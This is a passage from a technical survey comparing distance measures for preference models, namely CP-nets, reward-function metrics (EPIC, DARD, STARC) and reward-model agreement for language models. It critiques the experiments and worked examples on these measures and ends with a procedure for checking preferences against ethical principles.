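Loreggia and colleagues also don't explain whether they searched for pairs of nets that share an order or produced them in some other way, and the two methods could give nets with different properties. Random nets rarely share an order. In almost every random net with six features, one feature depends on all the others and so has to come last in the order. Two nets can share an order only if this feature is the same in both, which has a probability of 1 in 6, and the remaining features face similar restrictions. By this reasoning, fewer than 2% of random pairs with six features share an order. A catalogue of voting experiments describes their study as "not entirely clear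 to analyze".

#### Average errors that cancel

The experiment also measured the *mean percentage error*, which the paper defines for t sampled pairs as

(100/t) × Σ (KTD - approximation)/KTD.

This formula keeps the sign of each error, so overestimates cancel underestimates. If KTD is 0.5 for two pairs of nets and the approximation gives 0.4 and 0.6, the errors are 20% and -20%, and their mean is zero.

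The table for two-feature nets shows the same effect. I-CPD is 33% too low for 16 pairs, 11% too high for another 16, and exact for the rest. The printed formula gives a mean error of 5.4%, but the mean absolute error is 10.8%. The formula is also undefined for two identical nets because it divides by KTD, which is zero in that case.

For I-CPD on nets that don't share a feature order, the mean percentage error settled at around 7%, so I-CPD was too low by about 7% on average, relative to the true distance. This mean doesn't measure the size of a typical error, which could be much larger.

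Loreggia and colleagues write in one place that the average error is never more than 10%, and in another that the approximation itself is never more than 10% away from the true distance. Their experiment measured only averages, and earlier examples contradict the second statement. O-CPD is a third too low or too high for P and Q, depending on the feature order, and I-CPD is a quarter too low when the dinner net's main-course preference is reversed. The experiment therefore doesn't provide a limit on the error for a particular pair of nets.

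### CPMetric's results

Loreggia and colleagues tested their neural network on all pairs of the 100 nets of each size held out from training, and repeated this for ten different divisions of the 1,000 nets. Dividing the nets is stricter than dividing the pairs. With four or more features, hardly any test net also occurs in the training data, so the network cannot succeed by memorising individual nets.

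At seven features, the mean absolute error was 0.025 for the best version of the network and 0.037 for I-CPD. Absolute errors can't cancel, so these figures are more informative than the percentages from 2018. The network's advantage shrank as the number of features grew, from 54% less error at four features to 32% less at seven, because I-CPD became more accurate while the network's accuracy stayed about the same.

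The version that chooses among ten intervals did less well at seven features. It was off by an average of 0.33 intervals with either encoders trained from scratch or one joint autoencoder, and by 0.38 with two separate autoencoders. I-CPD was also off by 0.33.

At seven features, the trained network took 0.14 milliseconds per comparison, while I-CPD took 4.65. These times exclude training the network and computing the exact distances needed for training, so the network would save a retailer time overall only after a very large number of comparisons.

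#### Why distances cluster in the middle

Loreggia and colleagues report that the distances between random nets roughly follow a normal distribution. We can explain the position of its centre exactly. Suppose we compare a net A with a net B, and then with the reverse of B:

- If both nets rank a pair of outcomes, it adds 1 to one of the two distances and 0 to the other.
- If only one net ranks it, it adds p = 0.5 to both.
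- If neither ranks it, it adds nothing to either.

The two normalised distances therefore add up to 1. A uniform generator produces B and its reverse equally often, so the distribution is symmetric around its average of 0.5.

Most distances lie near this average because two random nets agree on some rows and disagree on others, and the agreements and disagreements largely balance out. Distances of exactly 0 and 1 are extremely rare because Allen and colleagues counted 481,776 nets with four features, and each net is at distance 0 only from itself and at distance 1 only from its reverse.

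When the true values cluster like this, a low average error may mean very little. If every distance were between 0.45 and 0.55, a program that always returned 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.05. A test therefore needs a constant guess as a baseline.

The CPMetric paper doesn't report the error from always answering 0.5, but it gives a related figure. Guessing randomly among the ten intervals, weighted by how common each is, would give an F-score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 0.19. If the distances are normally distributed around 0.5, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15, and always answering 0.5 would give a mean absolute error of about 0.12. CPMetric and I-CPD both do much better than that. But the estimate combines nets of all sizes, and the distances may be less spread out for nets with seven features, which would make the constant guess more accurate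 there.

#### The attempt to balance the data

Loreggia and colleagues tried to balance the data by thinning out the common distances in both the training and test data. The average error of the interval version rose from 0.27 to 0.63 intervals with three features, and from 0.25 to 0.50 with four.

Balanced training may have hurt the network, but the balanced test data also contained a larger share of very small and very large distances. If the network is less accurate at these distances, its average error would rise even if balanced training had no effect. The original test may therefore have made the network look more accurate near 0 and 1 than it is. Separating the two explanations would require testing both networks on the same data and reporting the errors for each range of distances.

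#### Two descriptions of the same distance

The CPMetric paper describes the normalised KTD with the number of outcomes as the divisor, which differs from the 2018 paper's description. With seven features, this divisor could give values as high as 63.5, so the reported errors would have to be read on a different scale.

Loreggia and colleagues probably used the 2018 version in practice, since they state that every net has exactly one other net at distance 1. Dividing by the number of all pairs would not match that statement either, because P would then be at distance 5/6 from its reverse. Still, anyone comparing new results with the published errors should first confirm which divisor the original program used.

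### Choosing the nearer of two nets

*Metric Learning for Value Alignment* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2019) tested CPMetric on 1,000 random triples of CP-nets for each size. The task was to identify which of two CP-nets was nearer to the third. For each measure, the table shows the best of the three versions of the network, and it also includes the average errors from the earlier test.

| Features | Error, CPMetric | Error, I-CPD | Nearer net correct, CPMetric | Nearer net correct, I-CPD |
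|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 85.8% | 91.8% |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.053 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 89.4% | 90.8% |
| 6 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 87.3% | 90.1% |
| 7 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 85.1% | 89.9% |

CPMetric has the smaller average error at every size, but I-CPD identifies the nearer net more often. With 1,000 triples, each percentage is uncertain by about two points, so the differences at four and five features could be due to chance, but those at three and seven are too large for that.

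Loreggia and colleagues suggest that the direction of the errors is responsible. If a method is too low by 0.05 for both nets, the errors cancel in the comparison, but the order may change if it is too low for one and too high for the other. I-CPD fits this explanation well in the two-feature example, where all its errors stretch the scale and none changes the order. A neural network's errors may vary more from pair to pair, even if they are smaller.

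I-CPD is therefore the better choice for finding the nearer of two nets, and CPMetric is better for estimating the distance itself. Someone who mainly needs comparisons could also train a network directly on triples. Loreggia and colleagues propose trying other training objectives but did not test any.

The percentage of correct choices also doesn't show how much a wrong choice matters. If two customers are at distances 0.50 and 0.51 from a third, confusing them is harmless. A more useful test would also report how much farther away the chosen net is, on average, than the nearest one. Success on random pairs of candidates also doesn't guarantee success at a retailer's usual task, which is to find the nearest of a thousand customers, some of whom may be at almost the same small distance.

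### What random nets say about real preferences

All three papers used the generator of Allen and colleagues, which gives every acyclic net of a chosen size the same probability, so the samples at least represent a well-defined population. Simpler generators often choose the arrows first and then fill in the tables, which makes some nets far more likely than others.

But that population probably doesn't look much like a group of people. The number of possible tables grows extremely fast with the number of parents, so most nets have many arrows. For five features, Allen and colleagues count 32 possible nets if the features form a chain and more than a million if one feature depends on the other four. The next table uses their counts to describe the average net.

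| Features | Nets | One feature depends on all others | No arrows | Pairs ranked by the average net | Pairs ranked without arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 67% | 33% | 94% | 83% |
| 3 | 488 | 74% | 1.6% | 89% | 68% |
| 4 | 481,776 | 88% | 0.003% | 84% | 54% |

With six features, 99.99% of nets have a feature that depends on all five others, so that feature's table has 32 rows. Few diners, for example, would choose a different wine for each of 32 combinations of starter, main course, dessert, season and company.

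The approximations differ most from KTD when many pairs are unranked. Nets without arrows leave the most pairs unranked, but a sample of 1,000 random nets with four or more features almost certainly contains none. If the nets for real preferences have few arrows, the published tests probably underestimate the errors.

Real people's preferences are also more alike than random nets. Customers of the same shop share habits and fashions, so many of their nets should be close together. Allen and colleagues describe an *urn model* that produces such similarities. It starts with one copy of every net, and each time it draws a net, it returns it with a fixed number of extra copies, so later draws are more likely to repeat earlier ones. With no extra copies, this is uniform sampling, which voting researchers call the *impartial culture*. It would help to change a few rows in each copy, since comparing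 exact copies only tests whether the computed distance is 0.

None of the three papers tests nets elicited from people. Loreggia and colleagues say they used random nets for lack of real data, and Allen and colleagues say no such data exists for CP-nets. Alkhiri and Mouhoub's experiments on their later distance between nets with constraints measure running time.

I-CPD can also be tested on some larger nets, because the formula given earlier gives the exact distance between two nets without arrows for any number of features. In the earlier example with ten features and one opposite preference, I-CPD is 60% too low, a far larger error than the averages for random nets. I-CPD is still always lower for the nearer of two such nets, because it and the exact distance both increase with the number of opposite preferences.

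Tree-shaped nets would extend the test to preferences with arrows. Outcomes are easy to compare in these nets, so a tester could closely estimate the KTD from sampled pairs of outcomes instead of computing it exactly, even with 20 or 30 features.

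## Comparing reward functions by how they rank policies

A CP-net or an LP-tree determines which of two outcomes ranks higher, but not by how much. A numerical model also gives the size of the difference, which matters when results are uncertain. Suppose one function gives three actions the values 0, 1 and 3, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3. Both rank the actions in the same order, so the Kendall tau distance between the rankings is 0. But an even chance of the first or third action is worth 1.5 on average under either function, which is better than the middle action under the first function and worse under the second.

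*Reinforcement learning* trains a program, the *agent*, by rewarding what it does. A *reward function* R(s, a, s') assigns a number to every *transition*, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s'. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent receives, each multiplied by a *discount factor* γ below 1 once for every step of delay. A reward function ranks policies by their expected return.

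In the example, always taking the middle action is one policy, and choosing between the other two by coin toss is another. Each choice of probabilities gives a different policy, so there are infinitely many pairs of policies, and we cannot compare two reward functions by counting the pairs they rank differently.

We could compare only the best policies. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) includes a distance that is zero whenever two reward functions have the same optimal policies. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) calls matching the best action the weakest of its three kinds of measure. The two functions above would again be at distance zero because the third action is best under both.

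*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows why comparing reward functions only by their best policies can be dangerous. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned a reward function that ranks them A, C, B. The agent behaves perfectly until something blocks the way to A, and then it goes to C instead of B. Finding the best policies also requires training an agent, which is slow, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward function.

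### Changes that leave the policy ranking intact

Very different reward functions can rank all policies alike. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, rely on a theorem by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate. In a given environment, two reward functions induce the same ordering of policies exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes:

- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
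- *Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s') - Φ(s) to the reward for each transition.
- *Redistribution over successor states* moves reward between the states that an action may lead to, but keeps the action's expected reward the same. For example, it could replace 2 points for heads and 0 for tails with 1 point for either.

Shaping doesn't change how policies rank, because it changes the return by -Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does later. Suppose a cleaning robot moves between a hall with potential 0 and a kitchen with potential 10, with γ = 0.9. Shaping adds 9 for entering the kitchen, -10 for leaving it, -1 for staying in it and 0 for staying in the hall. A robot that enters the kitchen gains 9. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 10, which the discount reduces to 9. If it stays forever, the discounted losses also add up to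 9, so the total change is 0 in both cases. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which all states have the same potential.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that redistribution also lets rewards for impossible transitions change freely, because no policy collects them.

A distance between reward functions should ignore all three changes, because engineers add shaping to speed up training and the scale of a learned reward function is often arbitrary. The straight-line distance between two lists of rewards fails this test. R and 100R can be far apart even though they rank all policies the same way. The distance also misses real differences, since 0.01R and -0.01R are close together but rank policies in opposite order.

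A distance that ignores these changes is a *pseudometric* on reward functions, which means it is a metric except that different functions can be at distance 0. If only functions that rank all policies the same way are at distance 0, the distance is a metric on the orderings.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first direct comparison of this kind, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It has two steps. The first converts each reward function into a *canonical form* without shaping:

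C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S')] - E[R(s, A, S')] - γE[R(S, A, S')]

S and S' are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. The middle terms subtract the average reward for leaving s and add the discounted average reward for leaving s', so the potentials cancel. The last term removes any constant.

If the robot's rewards consist only of shaping and each of the four moves is equally likely, the average reward is 4.5 for moves from the hall, -5.5 for moves from the kitchen and -0.5 overall. The canonical reward for entering the kitchen is then 9 - 0.9 × 5.5 - 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, as it should be for pure shaping.

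The second step is to draw transitions from a *coverage distribution*, compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms, and convert it into the *Pearson distance*, √((1 - ρ)/2). Using the correlation removes differences of scale. The result is 0 for equivalent functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The three actions form an environment with a single state, where the canonical form is each value minus the average. The two canonical forms are (-4/3, -1/3, 5/3) and (-5/3, 1/3, 4/3). Their correlation is 39/42, or 0.929, and the Pearson distance is 0.19.

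#### From angles to pairs

The correlation is also the cosine of the angle between the two canonical forms, treated as vectors. This angle, here 21.8 degrees, measures how often the two functions rank lotteries over the actions differently.

The difference between two lotteries over three actions is three numbers that add up to 0, so it is an arrow in the same plane as the canonical forms. A function ranks the first lottery higher when this arrow is within 90 degrees of the function's own arrow. The two functions therefore disagree when the difference arrow falls in either of two opposite wedges, each 21.8 degrees wide. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, they disagree on 43.6/360, or about 12%, of lottery pairs.

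Uniformly drawn lotteries do not quite meet this condition, and Ha and Haddawy's formula for them gives 1/9, or 11%. The angle is therefore a continuous version of counting pairs, and it reflects a disagreement that does not show up in Kendall tau over the three actions.

The same conversion works with more than three actions:

| Pearson distance | Angle | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.7° | 3% |
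| 0.19 | 21.8° | 12% |
| 0.27 | 31.3° | 17% |
| 0.50 | 60° | 33% |
| 0.71 | 90° | 50% |
| 1 | 180° | 100% |

Skalse and colleagues extend the geometry to decisions over many steps. They describe each policy by how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of each transition's frequency times its reward, so how a reward function ranks two policies again depends only on the direction of the difference between their frequencies. But the environment limits which directions can occur, so the last column is only a rough guide for policies.

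#### What EPIC guarantees

EPIC needs no model of the environment, but it does need the reward for any combination of states and action, including impossible ones. In return, Gleave and colleagues bound the loss from optimising the wrong function. An optimal policy for R_B falls short of an optimal policy for R_A, by R_A's own standard, by at most

16K × ‖R_A‖ × D/(1 - γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of the rewards, and K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two policies make.

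The bound is very loose. For the three actions, with a single decision and equal coverage, the bound is above 16, although the worst possible choice loses only 3 and the actual loss is 0. The bound is useful mainly because it shows that the loss shrinks to zero as the distance does, in any environment with adequate coverage.

Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions on a small grid where an agent can reach its goal along a path beside a cliff. One function penalises falling off the cliff, and the other rewards only the path. Both have the same optimal policy as long as every step succeeds, so comparing trained agents would show no difference. However, the EPIC distance between the functions is 0.27, and their optimal policies differ once the agent may slip.

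The main experiment uses PointMaze, in which an agent steers around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions by several methods, measured each function's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and trained new agents on the learned functions. Agents trained on the true reward had an average return of -5.2.

| Reward function | Random moves | Expert moves | Mixture | Return after training |
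|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | -5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | -5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | -27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | -30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | -30.4 |

For the four learned functions, a small distance from the true reward predicts a good return, and their order stays the same whichever coverage distribution is used. The two functions closest to the true reward also produced much better agents than the other two in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

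Gleave and colleagues designed the last function, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves alone and expert moves alone rarely reach that state, so the distance computed from either is tiny, but an agent trained on Mirage fails completely. Only the mixture of the two covers enough of the maze to reveal the problem.

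### DARD

Another difficulty with EPIC, raised by Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, is that it uses impossible transitions. A household robot never teleports across a room, so a reward function learned from its experience gives that move an arbitrary value, which EPIC includes in its averages.

Suppose the robot in the hall-and-kitchen example cannot stay in the hall, but a learned reward function wrongly assigns a reward of 20 instead of 0 to staying there. This error changes EPIC's canonical reward for entering the kitchen from 0 to -14.5, although it affects no policy.

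Wulfe and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, replaces the randomly drawn states with states that the agent can reach:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S'')] - E[R(s, A, S')] - γE[R(S', A, S'')]

S' is now a state that may follow s, and S'' is one that may follow s'. The second step still computes the Pearson distance. The canonical reward for entering the kitchen is again 0 because every term uses only possible moves. DARD therefore needs a *transition model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. In the experiments, learned models mostly gave nearly the same distances as the hand-specified or simulated ones.

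Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent heads for a goal and avoids moving balls, and in Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target. The table gives distances from the true reward, computed using a coverage distribution generated by random actions.

| Environment | Reward function | EPIC | DARD | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
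| Bouncing Balls | Learned from reward labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | Learned from reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC places both learned functions nearly as far from the true reward as an uncorrelated function would be, although agents trained on them did well. In Reacher, it also places the much worse function closer to the true reward. DARD ranks the functions correctly in both environments, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 in Reacher hardly suggest that one agent's return will be less than half the other's.

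The returns are also an imperfect standard. In Bouncing Balls, agents trained on the learned reward functions did better than agents trained on the true reward, probably because the learned functions approximate a shaped version of the true reward that makes training easier.

DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, as with a robot that moves in tiny steps and gets more reward the closer it is to its goal. The canonical form subtracts nearby rewards from each other, which leaves mostly noise. Wulfe and colleagues also give no bound on the loss from optimising the wrong reward function.

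### STARC

Skalse and colleagues argue that neither method removes enough. EPIC and DARD ignore scaling and shaping, but not redistribution over successor states.

EPIC and DARD can assign a small distance to two reward functions that rank policies in opposite order. Suppose a fair coin toss follows every action, and both functions add 100 points for heads and subtract 100 for tails. One also gives 1 point for turning left, and the other gives 1 point for turning right. The agent controls only its turns, so the functions rank every pair of policies in opposite order, apart from ties. But with equal coverage, the EPIC and DARD distances are both only 0.005, because the coin accounts for nearly all the variation in reward.

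Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC metrics, in three steps:

1. Convert each reward function to a canonical form that removes both shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide it by a measure of its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For the first step, they suggest choosing any fixed policy and computing V(s), its expected return from each state s. The canonical reward for taking action a in state s is then the average of R(s, a, S') - V(s) + γV(S') over the states S' the action may lead to. They call this Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). In the coin-toss example, this averaging removes the effect of the toss, and the two reward functions become exact opposites.

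VAL also ignores impossible moves, because its averages never include them. DARD does not always ignore them. When it computes the canonical reward for staying in the kitchen, its last term may include a move between two states that can each follow the kitchen but not each other, such as a move from the hall to the hall. The erroneous 20 then changes the result from 0 to -4.5. Skalse and colleagues prove the same point with three states in a fixed cycle, where two reward functions that differ only on impossible moves rank all policies alike but have a positive DARD distance.

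For the three actions, VAL with equal probabilities gives the same centred values as EPIC. Scaling each vector of centred values to unit length and taking the Euclidean distance between the vectors gives 0.38, twice the Pearson distance.

#### Bounds in both directions

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. It also limits how much they can disagree. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the two functions. If J₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

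J₁(π₁) - J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ - min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U. The left-hand side is the loss from switching from π₁ to π₂, and the bracket is the range between the best and worst policies. There is also a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant L, which some pair of policies always reaches. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other pseudometric with both properties stays within constant multiples of every STARC metric.

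EPIC has neither property. Its own bound measures the loss relative to the size of the rewards, which the coin toss makes enormous, rather than relative to the range that policies can affect. The simplest case where the lower bound fails is an environment with one action. Only one policy exists there, so all reward functions rank policies alike, but the EPIC distance between two reward functions can still be positive.

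Gleave and colleagues would accept the second point, since they note that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, because in some the agent's actions make no difference. STARC avoids this by fixing the environment, so the disagreement is partly about what the distance is for. STARC measures the right ordering for an agent that stays in a known environment. If the agent may later face different rules, for instance because it learns to influence the coin, the shared reward for heads matters again, and EPIC takes it into account.

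The constants in these bounds depend on the environment and can be large. For example, one reward function might value 1,000 actions at 1 to 1,000 points, and a second might be identical except that it gives the worst action 1,001. The two functions disagree on only 0.2% of the pairs of actions. The Pearson distance is 0.055, and the straight-line STARC distance is 0.11 out of a possible 2. But an agent that optimises the second function always takes the worst action, earning 1 point instead of 1,000. If we measure size and distance by the largest single entry instead, the STARC distance is 2, the maximum. All STARC metrics are equivalent up to constants, but here the constant is large enough that the straight-line distance is small even though the agent takes the worst action.

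#### How well the distances predict losses

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They measured how closely each distance correlated with the loss from optimising the wrong function.

| Distance | Correlation with the loss |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, straight-line distance | 0.856 |
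| STARC with VAL, sum of absolute differences | 0.873 |

When the second and third steps were the same, VAL did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 cases. The choice of those steps also matters, since one version of EPIC that used largest entries had a correlation of only 0.052. A measure that detects the single bad action among 1,000 may therefore predict typical losses poorly.

The second experiment is less encouraging. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances from samples, because the environment is continuous. The estimates put four other functions in the expected order:

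| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The opposite reward | 1.71 |

However, the first distance should be 0, not 0.90, and the last should be 2. A distance of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, or opposite preferences on about 30% of pairs, yet these two functions never disagree. Skalse and colleagues suspect that sampling noise can only increase the estimate. The method can still rank candidates, but its estimates should not be taken as actual distances.

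#### When few transitions are available

All three methods need a lot of data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, though an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The sample version of EPIC divides by the number of transitions that should be present, so missing ones distort the averages.

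A simulation tested how missing transitions affect EPIC, using eight states and a reward whose canonical value should always be the same. With complete data, EPIC's result did not vary. Its standard deviation rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their own distance, SRRD, adds four more averages to the canonical form, which cancels the potentials without requiring every transition to be in the data. In tests on seven domains, including the game StarCraft II, they report that SRRD rated rewards from the same agent as more similar, and rewards from different agents as less similar, than EPIC and DARD did. It still ignores only differences in scaling and shaping, so it would give a misleading result for the coin toss too.

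Nyanhongo and colleagues reject STARC for large problems because it needs value functions. Computing these can take about as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. This objection has some force, but VAL needs the values of only one policy, which can be a random policy rather than an optimised one.

### Going back to counting pairs

A simpler approach is to choose a finite set of behaviours and count pairs after all. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call their version the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states and actions. The coefficient compares a person's ranking of trajectories, or of lotteries over them, with the ranking by expected return:

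(P - Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q is the number in opposite order, and X and Y are the numbers of pairs tied in only one of the two rankings. This is Kendall's correlation coefficient adjusted for ties, so it again runs from 1 to -1. Unlike EPIC, DARD and STARC, it does not require a true reward function, though it can also compare two reward functions. Shaping does not affect it in long-running tasks, as long as all trajectories have the same distribution of starting states.

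The coefficient depends heavily on which behaviours we compare. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash -50. A driver who crashes on 10% of trips has an expected return of 4, which is better than staying parked. If we change the crash to -100, the three trajectories keep their order, but the reckless driver's expected return falls to -1, below staying parked. Comparing only the three trajectories gives a coefficient of 1, which does not reflect this reversal. Including the reckless driver puts one of six pairs in opposite order and lowers the coefficient to 0.67.

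In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the coefficient led to a 41% higher success rate in choosing reward functions that produced good policies. The sample is small, but the task is realistic, since engineers often have to choose between candidate rewards without knowing the true one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the idea from hand-tuning rewards to learning them.

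### Agreement between reward models for language models

Developers of language models usually compare reward functions by counting the pairs of responses they rank the same way. A *reward model*, trained on people's choices between two responses, scores each response to a prompt. A language model is a policy that picks its response to each prompt at random, with some responses more likely than others.

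Reward functions can give different raw scores and still rank policies the same way. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt changes no policy's rank, because the policy does not choose its prompts. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that their scores for a single response had a variance between 3 and 14. This shows that the scores are unstable, but not that the models rank responses differently.

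*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how reward models rank items that people had ranked on a website by choosing between two at a time. The average Kendall correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a model and people. Ignoring ties, this means that two models disagree on about 22% of pairs, and a model and people on about 36%. Models may disagree more with people partly because the website showed its users pictures and let them answer by personal taste.

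The most common measure of a reward model is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of test pairs on which it gives the higher score to the response that people chose. *RMGAP* (2026) evaluates 24 reward model configurations and adds stricter measures, one of which requires the model to give the best of several responses the highest score. If a model is right on 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it picks the best of four responses only 73% of the time.

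Under the sampling bound from earlier, a large random test set gives a good estimate of the share of pairs on which two preference orderings agree, but only for pairs like those in the set.

Pairwise agreement measures whether two reward models rank responses in the same order, but not whether they agree on the size of the differences. Suppose two reward models give three responses to a prompt the scores (0, 1, 3) and (0, 2, 3). They agree on every pair of responses, but disagree on whether a language model that always gives the middle response is better than one that gives each of the others half the time. Training with one reward model could therefore push a language model in a different direction than training with the other.

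The test pairs may also be easier than the ones that matter. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 people rated each response, and reward models' scores matched the average human rating much less well where those people disagreed. A test set of only clear cases therefore overstates the agreement on all pairs.

Optimisation causes the third problem. Skalse and colleagues object to test sets because training moves the policy towards responses that the test set may not contain. Training especially favours responses with undeservedly high scores. The single misjudged action among 1,000 would lower a reward model's pairwise accuracy by only 0.2%, but a language model that searched for the highest score would find that action every time.

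*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selects the pairs of responses on which every two reward models disagree most, and has a language model judge which response is better. These judgements matched human ones in 92.5% to 94.5% of cases. Selecting five pairs of responses for every two models gave nearly the same ranking of reward models as selecting 100, while rankings from ten random pairs varied much more from run to run.

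Because the method selects pairs on which two reward models disagree, those pairs can't be used to estimate how often the models disagree. The method also searches a fixed pool of responses, so it can miss an error like Mirage that appears only in responses nobody has generated yet. Adding responses from language models trained on each reward model would make such errors easier to find, much as mixing random and expert moves did in the maze.

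## Using a distance to check preferences against ethical principles

Loreggia and colleagues developed their distances between CP-nets partly to detect when a person's preferences conflict with a law, a safety rule or an ethical principle. In their view, the principle should then override the preference. They write the principles as a second CP-net over the same features and measure how far apart the two nets are.

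### The two-threshold procedure

Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe how to use this distance to make a decision. The names t₁ and t₂ for the two thresholds come from cartabinaria's *Lesson 5_Value_Alignment*, student notes on a 2021 lecture by Loreggia.

1. Compute the distance between the preference net and the principles net, using one of the approximations.
2. If it is at most t₁, choose the person's favourite option.
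3. Otherwise, go down the person's preference ordering until an option is closer than t₂ to the best option according to the principles.

Step 3 needs a distance between two individual options, which neither account defines. The obvious choice is to count the features on which the options differ, but this can give badly wrong results.

A driver chooses a route, a speed and whether to take a phone call. The driver prefers the street past a school to the longer ring road, driving fast to driving slowly, and taking the call to ignoring it. Under the ethical principles, it is better to take the ring road and ignore the call. Driving fast is better on the ring road, to keep up with the traffic, but driving slowly is better past the school. With the features in the order route, speed, call, O-CPD is 24/28, or 0.86, so any reasonable t₁ leads to step 3. The best option under the principles is to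 drive fast on the ring road and ignore the call.

The table lists the driver's four favourite options, with their features in the same order. An option breaks a rule when it has the value ranked lower in the relevant row of the principles' table.

| Option | Features that differ from the principles' best | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| school, fast, call | 2 | 3 |
| school, fast, no call | 1 | 2 |
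| school, slow, call | 3 | 2 |
| school, slow, no call | 2 | 1 |

If we count differing features and set t₂ to 2, the search stops at the second option, speeding past the school without the phone. The principles rank only one of the eight options below it. By this measure it is close to the best option because the speed is "fast" in both, although a speed that is right on the ring road is wrong past a school. Counting broken rules instead leads to the fourth option, driving slowly past the school with no call, which is a much more sensible compromise.

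The driver's net has no arrows, so it doesn't determine a complete order for the procedure to go down. If the call comes first in the feature order, counting broken rules gives a different compromise, in which the driver takes the call on the ring road. The net doesn't record which compromise the driver would prefer, so the procedure needs an order of importance for the features from another source.

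Going through the options one at a time can also take far too long. Suppose a person disagrees with the principles on all of 50 independent features and may break at most five rules. The first acceptable option is about number 35 trillion on the list. A single pass through the features finds the same option. At each feature, we take the person's preferred value, given the values already chosen. Once five rules have been broken, we follow the principles wherever they conflict with the person's preferences. This works because we can always complete a partial choice without breaking any more rules.

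### A small distance can hide a forbidden favourite

Step 2 does not include a check of the option that the person is about to choose. Suppose a doctor makes ten yes-or-no decisions about a patient's treatment, and the last is whether to add a painkiller. The doctor's preferences on the first nine match those of the principles, and none of these preferences depends on another decision. The doctor always prefers to add the painkiller. The principles also favour adding it, except when the other nine decisions are exactly the combination the doctor likes best, because the painkiller is dangerous with that combination.

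Once the painkiller has the same parents in both nets, its table has 512 rows, and the nets differ on one of them. Every distance between the nets is tiny:

| Distance | Exact value | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| O-CPD | 1/523,776 | 0.000002 |
| I-CPD, sum over rows | 1/9,728 | 0.0001 |
| Swap-pair distance | 1/5,120 | 0.0002 |
| Normalised KTD, p = 0.5 | 256.5/58,536 | 0.004 |

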